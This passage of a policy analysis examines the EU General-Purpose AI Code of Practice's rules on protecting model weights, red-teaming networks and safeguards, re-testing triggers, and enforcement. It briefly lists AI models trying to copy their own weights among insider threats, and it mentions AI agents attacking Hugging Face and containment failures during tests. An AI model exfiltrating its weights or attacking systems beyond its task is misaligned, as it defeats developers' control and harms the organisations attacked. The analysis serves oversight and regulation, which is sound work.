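The glossary describes the outside attackers as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They start with major hacking infrastructure but no access to the target. Insiders include disgruntled employees, senior managers, industrial spies who have already got in, and AI models that try to copy their own weights. These are roughly the attackers that RAND's SL3 should stop.

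The compulsory list does not include state hackers, but developers must also include "other expected threat actors", taking into account their models' current and expected capabilities. Each developer initially decides for itself whether to include states, though one whose model would obviously interest a foreign intelligence service would find it hard to justify leaving them out.

Under Measure 6.2, developers then adopt the protections in Appendix 4, which they may introduce in stages as a model's capabilities grow. Some protections are specific. Developers must keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights, and encryption must provide at least 256-bit security. Under Appendix 4.3, they must check at least every six months who and what has access to unreleased weights, so an unneeded permission could stay active for three months on average. Developers should also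 limit the rate of outgoing data and the number of people with less restricted access, but they choose both limits themselves.

### Tests against intruders

Appendix 4.5 covers the evidence that these protections work. Its main tests are:

| What the developer needs to check | Test | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the security measures are effective | Independent outside review, if the company's own expertise is inadequate | "Regular", as appropriate |
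| Control of network and physical access | Red-teaming | "Frequent", as appropriate |
| Network software | Competitive bug bounty for public-facing endpoints | As appropriate |
| Protection against insiders | Integrity tests of staff | "Periodic" |

Developers should also give outsiders a secure way to report flaws, install software that detects intruders, and have a security team that responds to its alerts.

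These tests cover buildings and employees as well as networks, so they check several routes to the weights that a public bounty can't. The clause on outside reviews is much weaker because it exempts any company that considers its own experts good enough, and a company with poor security expertise may not realise that they aren't.

The bounty clause also lets the developer decide the scope and rewards. Hacktron broke into OpenAI through a public-facing forum, but the Code has no rule on whether a bounty must include software that a supplier runs.

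### Stricter rules for testing safeguards

Appendix 4.5 concerns people who break into a company's systems. Jailbreaks fall under Appendix 3.3, which requires developers to test their safeguards against attack, using at least state-of-the-art techniques. The more a developer relies on a safeguard in judging a model's risks acceptable, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard. It must also consider how likely the safeguard is to become less effective later.

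The Code requires independent evaluators to take part in testing, even when the developer has enough expertise of its own. There are two exceptions. The first is when the model is similar to, or safer than, one the developer may treat as a safe reference. The second is when the developer has searched properly, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified.

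The evaluators also need enough time. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, including the time to design the tests and analyse the results. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra before its release. This may not be a breach, since the 20 days are an example and cover more than access to the model, but three days seems too short to design, run and analyse a new evaluation.

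The reporting rules for model evaluations and security also differ. Before a model goes on the market, its developer must send a Model Report on the model's risks and protections to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must include all relevant results from model evaluations, a description of how the developer ran them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. For security, the developer must describe its protections, explain how they meet the Security Goal, and attach any available reports from outside reviewers. No clause explicitly requires the developer to report the results of its own red-teaming against intruders.

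Those results are sensitive because a list of weaknesses in a company's network would help a thief. But the AI Office is bound by confidentiality, and developers already send it sensitive details of their safeguards. A company could at least report how many operations its red team ran, what access the team started with, and how often the team reached the weights.

### How often is "frequent"?

The Code does not set an interval, a budget or a pass mark for red-teaming. One company could have two employees spend a week each year trying to get into its network, another could hire a team of ten for three months, and both could describe their testing as frequent enough for the risks.

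The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so a developer can't use the word to justify whatever is convenient. Its definition of an outside attacker also gives a rough measure of attacker effort. Ten people working for three months (about 13 weeks) put in 130 person-weeks, while two employees working for one week put in two. If the first company's Security Goal covers the attackers in the glossary, its annual test uses about one sixty-fifth of the effort the company claims it can withstand. Its testers may know the network well enough to need less time, but probably not that much less.

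Elsewhere, Samwald and colleagues explicitly require developers who measure a model's dangerous abilities to at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse it. A similar requirement for security red teams would have made "appropriate" much easier to judge.

The definition of "appropriate" also refers to best practice, which the glossary defines as whatever developers of these models accept as best. If most of them tested their networks once a year, annual testing could become the accepted standard even if attackers improved much faster. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently, and it could agree on a minimum testing frequency without rewriting the text.

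Developers may also replace any listed protection with another that achieves the same objective, if they justify the change in the Model Report. A company could drop its bounty and pay several outside firms to test its public-facing endpoints. That might be an improvement, since a contract can require the firms to report failed attacks as well as successful ones. But the objective here, "validation of network software integrity", has no pass mark, so the AI Office would struggle to show that a weaker substitute had failed to meet it.

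### The minimum that disappeared

Earlier drafts were more specific. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) had developers reassess risks at least every six months while a model was in use. Its proposed targets included rerunning all evaluations relevant to the highest level of risk every six months, and half of those relevant to lower levels. For the most serious risks, developers would have spent 75% as many engineering hours on drawing out a model's abilities as on their largest internal project unrelated to safety.

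The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) dropped the numerical targets but required developers to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent" and work towards higher levels. The final version replaced this minimum with "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection".

The change affected the tests more than the choice of attackers, because the final glossary describes much the same attackers as the draft. RAND's recommendations for SL3 include continuous penetration tests and an elite outside red team, so a company that claimed to meet the draft's minimum without them would have needed to explain why. Under the final Code, the company describes how far its protections align with relevant standards or guidance, and RAND's report is only an example.

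The scope also seems to have narrowed. The third draft covered unreleased weights together with training data, code and "algorithmic insights" (knowledge of how to train a better model). The final commitment covers models and their physical infrastructure, and the detailed protections mostly concern the weights.

### Flexibility or fixed minimums

Companies had asked for more freedom. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called the proposed security measures too prescriptive. It argued that fixed shares of engineering hours would lock in current methods and discourage automation. This criticism is fair, because a company that built software to do a month of red-teaming overnight would need fewer hours and so would look less careful by that measure.

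The paper also objected to reports every six months, saying they would divert safety staff to redundant documents. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, from the same register, argued that outside assessment should be optional. It pointed out that there were few qualified assessors and no established way to judge their work, and suggested accepting bug bounties as another way to involve outsiders. But bounties don't usually record failed attacks, so they would be a poor replacement for an assessment.

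RAND's levels would also have been awkward as a legal minimum, because RAND did not design them for that purpose. Companies and regulators could have argued at length over what "SL3 or equivalent" meant.

The case for fixed minimums is that companies have a reason to interpret vague duties in the least demanding way, particularly when a competitor is about to release a model. A minimum also lets a regulator identify a failure without first deciding what good security requires. The drafters wrote in the third draft that developers should clearly understand how to meet each measure, and that measures should be hard to circumvent. However, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) reported that the drafters also wanted the Code to be flexible enough to adapt as technology changed.

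A company that meets a fixed minimum may stop looking for flaws. This is a stronger argument against prescribing methods than against prescribing a minimum frequency. The final Code already allows at most six months between access checks, and it could just as easily set a maximum interval for red-teaming and let testers choose the attacks. Publishing or reporting the number of attempts would not lock in any method either.

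The debate has continued since the Code took effect. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic favour standards that industry develops alongside government oversight. The companies argue that such standards could keep up with rapid change and prevent a "race to the bottom". Whether the standards would do so depends on how far the companies agree to limit their own discretion.

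### When developers have to test again

The Code combines a calendar with events that require a new assessment:

| Trigger | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Points it chooses in advance, such as a stage of training or an amount of computing power | Run lighter, often automated tests |
| Release of a model | Complete a full risk assessment first |
| Material change in the model's abilities, tools or use | Reassess the risks and update the Model Report |
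| Serious incident or near miss that undermines the case for the model's safety | Reassess the risks and update the Model Report |
| Six months since the last report on one of its most capable models | Send the AI Office an updated report, with some exceptions |
| Twelve months after release, and yearly from then on | Review its overall safety framework, or sooner if there is reason to doubt it |

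A developer that deliberately changes a model already on the market must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Giving a model web access could therefore require more testing even if its weights stayed the same. The developer doesn't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

An incident at another company can also be a trigger if it involved a similar model. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, developers of comparable models had reason to check whether their own assessments still held. A major advance in testing methods can be a trigger too. For example, AISI's automated jailbreaking technique could show that a safeguard was much weaker than earlier tests suggested.

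These event triggers are important because a developer can skip the six-monthly report if the model's abilities, behaviour and access to tools haven't changed. But the strength of a safeguard also depends on the attackers, whose tools can improve considerably in six months. If better attacks seriously undermined the developer's case for the model's safety, it would still have to update its report, but only if it noticed. Attacking the safeguards again on a fixed date would remove that uncertainty.

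The developer can also skip the report if it will release a more capable model within a month. This avoids duplicate work, although customers may keep using the older model for much longer.

Serious incidents have their own reporting deadlines. A developer has two days to report its model's involvement in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a theft of weights. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, so an undetected theft would not trigger the deadline. The developer must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

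### Models that need no protection from theft

A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing such a model, since a better one is available for free. The exemption lets companies spend their security budgets on more capable models.

The exemption contains no instructions for deciding whether a model is "less capable" when its test results are mixed. For example, a closed model might score lower than an open one on most tests but be better at designing proteins. Elsewhere in the Code, a developer that wants to treat a model as no riskier than an older one must show that it scores no higher on any relevant benchmark, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. Applying the same rule to the exemption would close most of this gap.

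The protected period may also be short. If open models caught up with closed ones in every field as quickly as AISI found they had in cybersecurity, a developer could stop protecting a closed model's weights under the Code within about half a year. The exemption covers only security against theft and unauthorised access, so the developer would still have to test the model's safeguards.

### Enforcement since August 2026

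The Act's duties began to apply to new general-purpose models on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, order corrective measures, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn.

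The percentage is the higher figure for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million, far more than the €1 million budget of the outside attackers described in the Code. Even a 1% chance of the maximum fine would justify spending €3 million on tests that removed the risk. But that chance depends on whether the Commission can prove a breach, which is difficult if the duty is vague.

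The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that they went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia after several hacking incidents involving AI models. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One required the 30 or more companies to answer questions about copyright and training data. The other, sent to developers of some of the most advanced models, concerned security against physical, human and AI-related threats, independent evaluations, and monitoring after release.

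Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission sent requests to only some developers because it had already been in close contact with others (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). She later named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies as recipients (Rhein-Zeitung, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). The requests are legally binding, and a company can be fined for an incomplete or misleading answer, but they are not findings that a company has broken the law. On 11 October, Arab48 reported that the Commission was still reviewing the replies.

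The answers could give the Commission its first detailed comparison of how often companies attack their own networks, who does the testing and what they count as a success. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments for this purpose and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI. Those environments will need strong containment, given what happened during other organisations' tests in 2026. They would help the Commission examine models and safeguards more than company networks, which would need a different kind of test.

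### Comparison with US state laws

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks and protect unreleased weights. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. Neither law requires adversarial testing, although a company may promise it in its framework.

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, whereas the European Code sets no fixed interval for red-teaming. But an auditor can check records and interview staff without attacking anything, so the audits may not test security. Of these laws, only the EU's AI Act clearly requires adversarial testing, and the testing it requires is of the model. Only the voluntary Code includes red-teaming of the developer's network and buildings.
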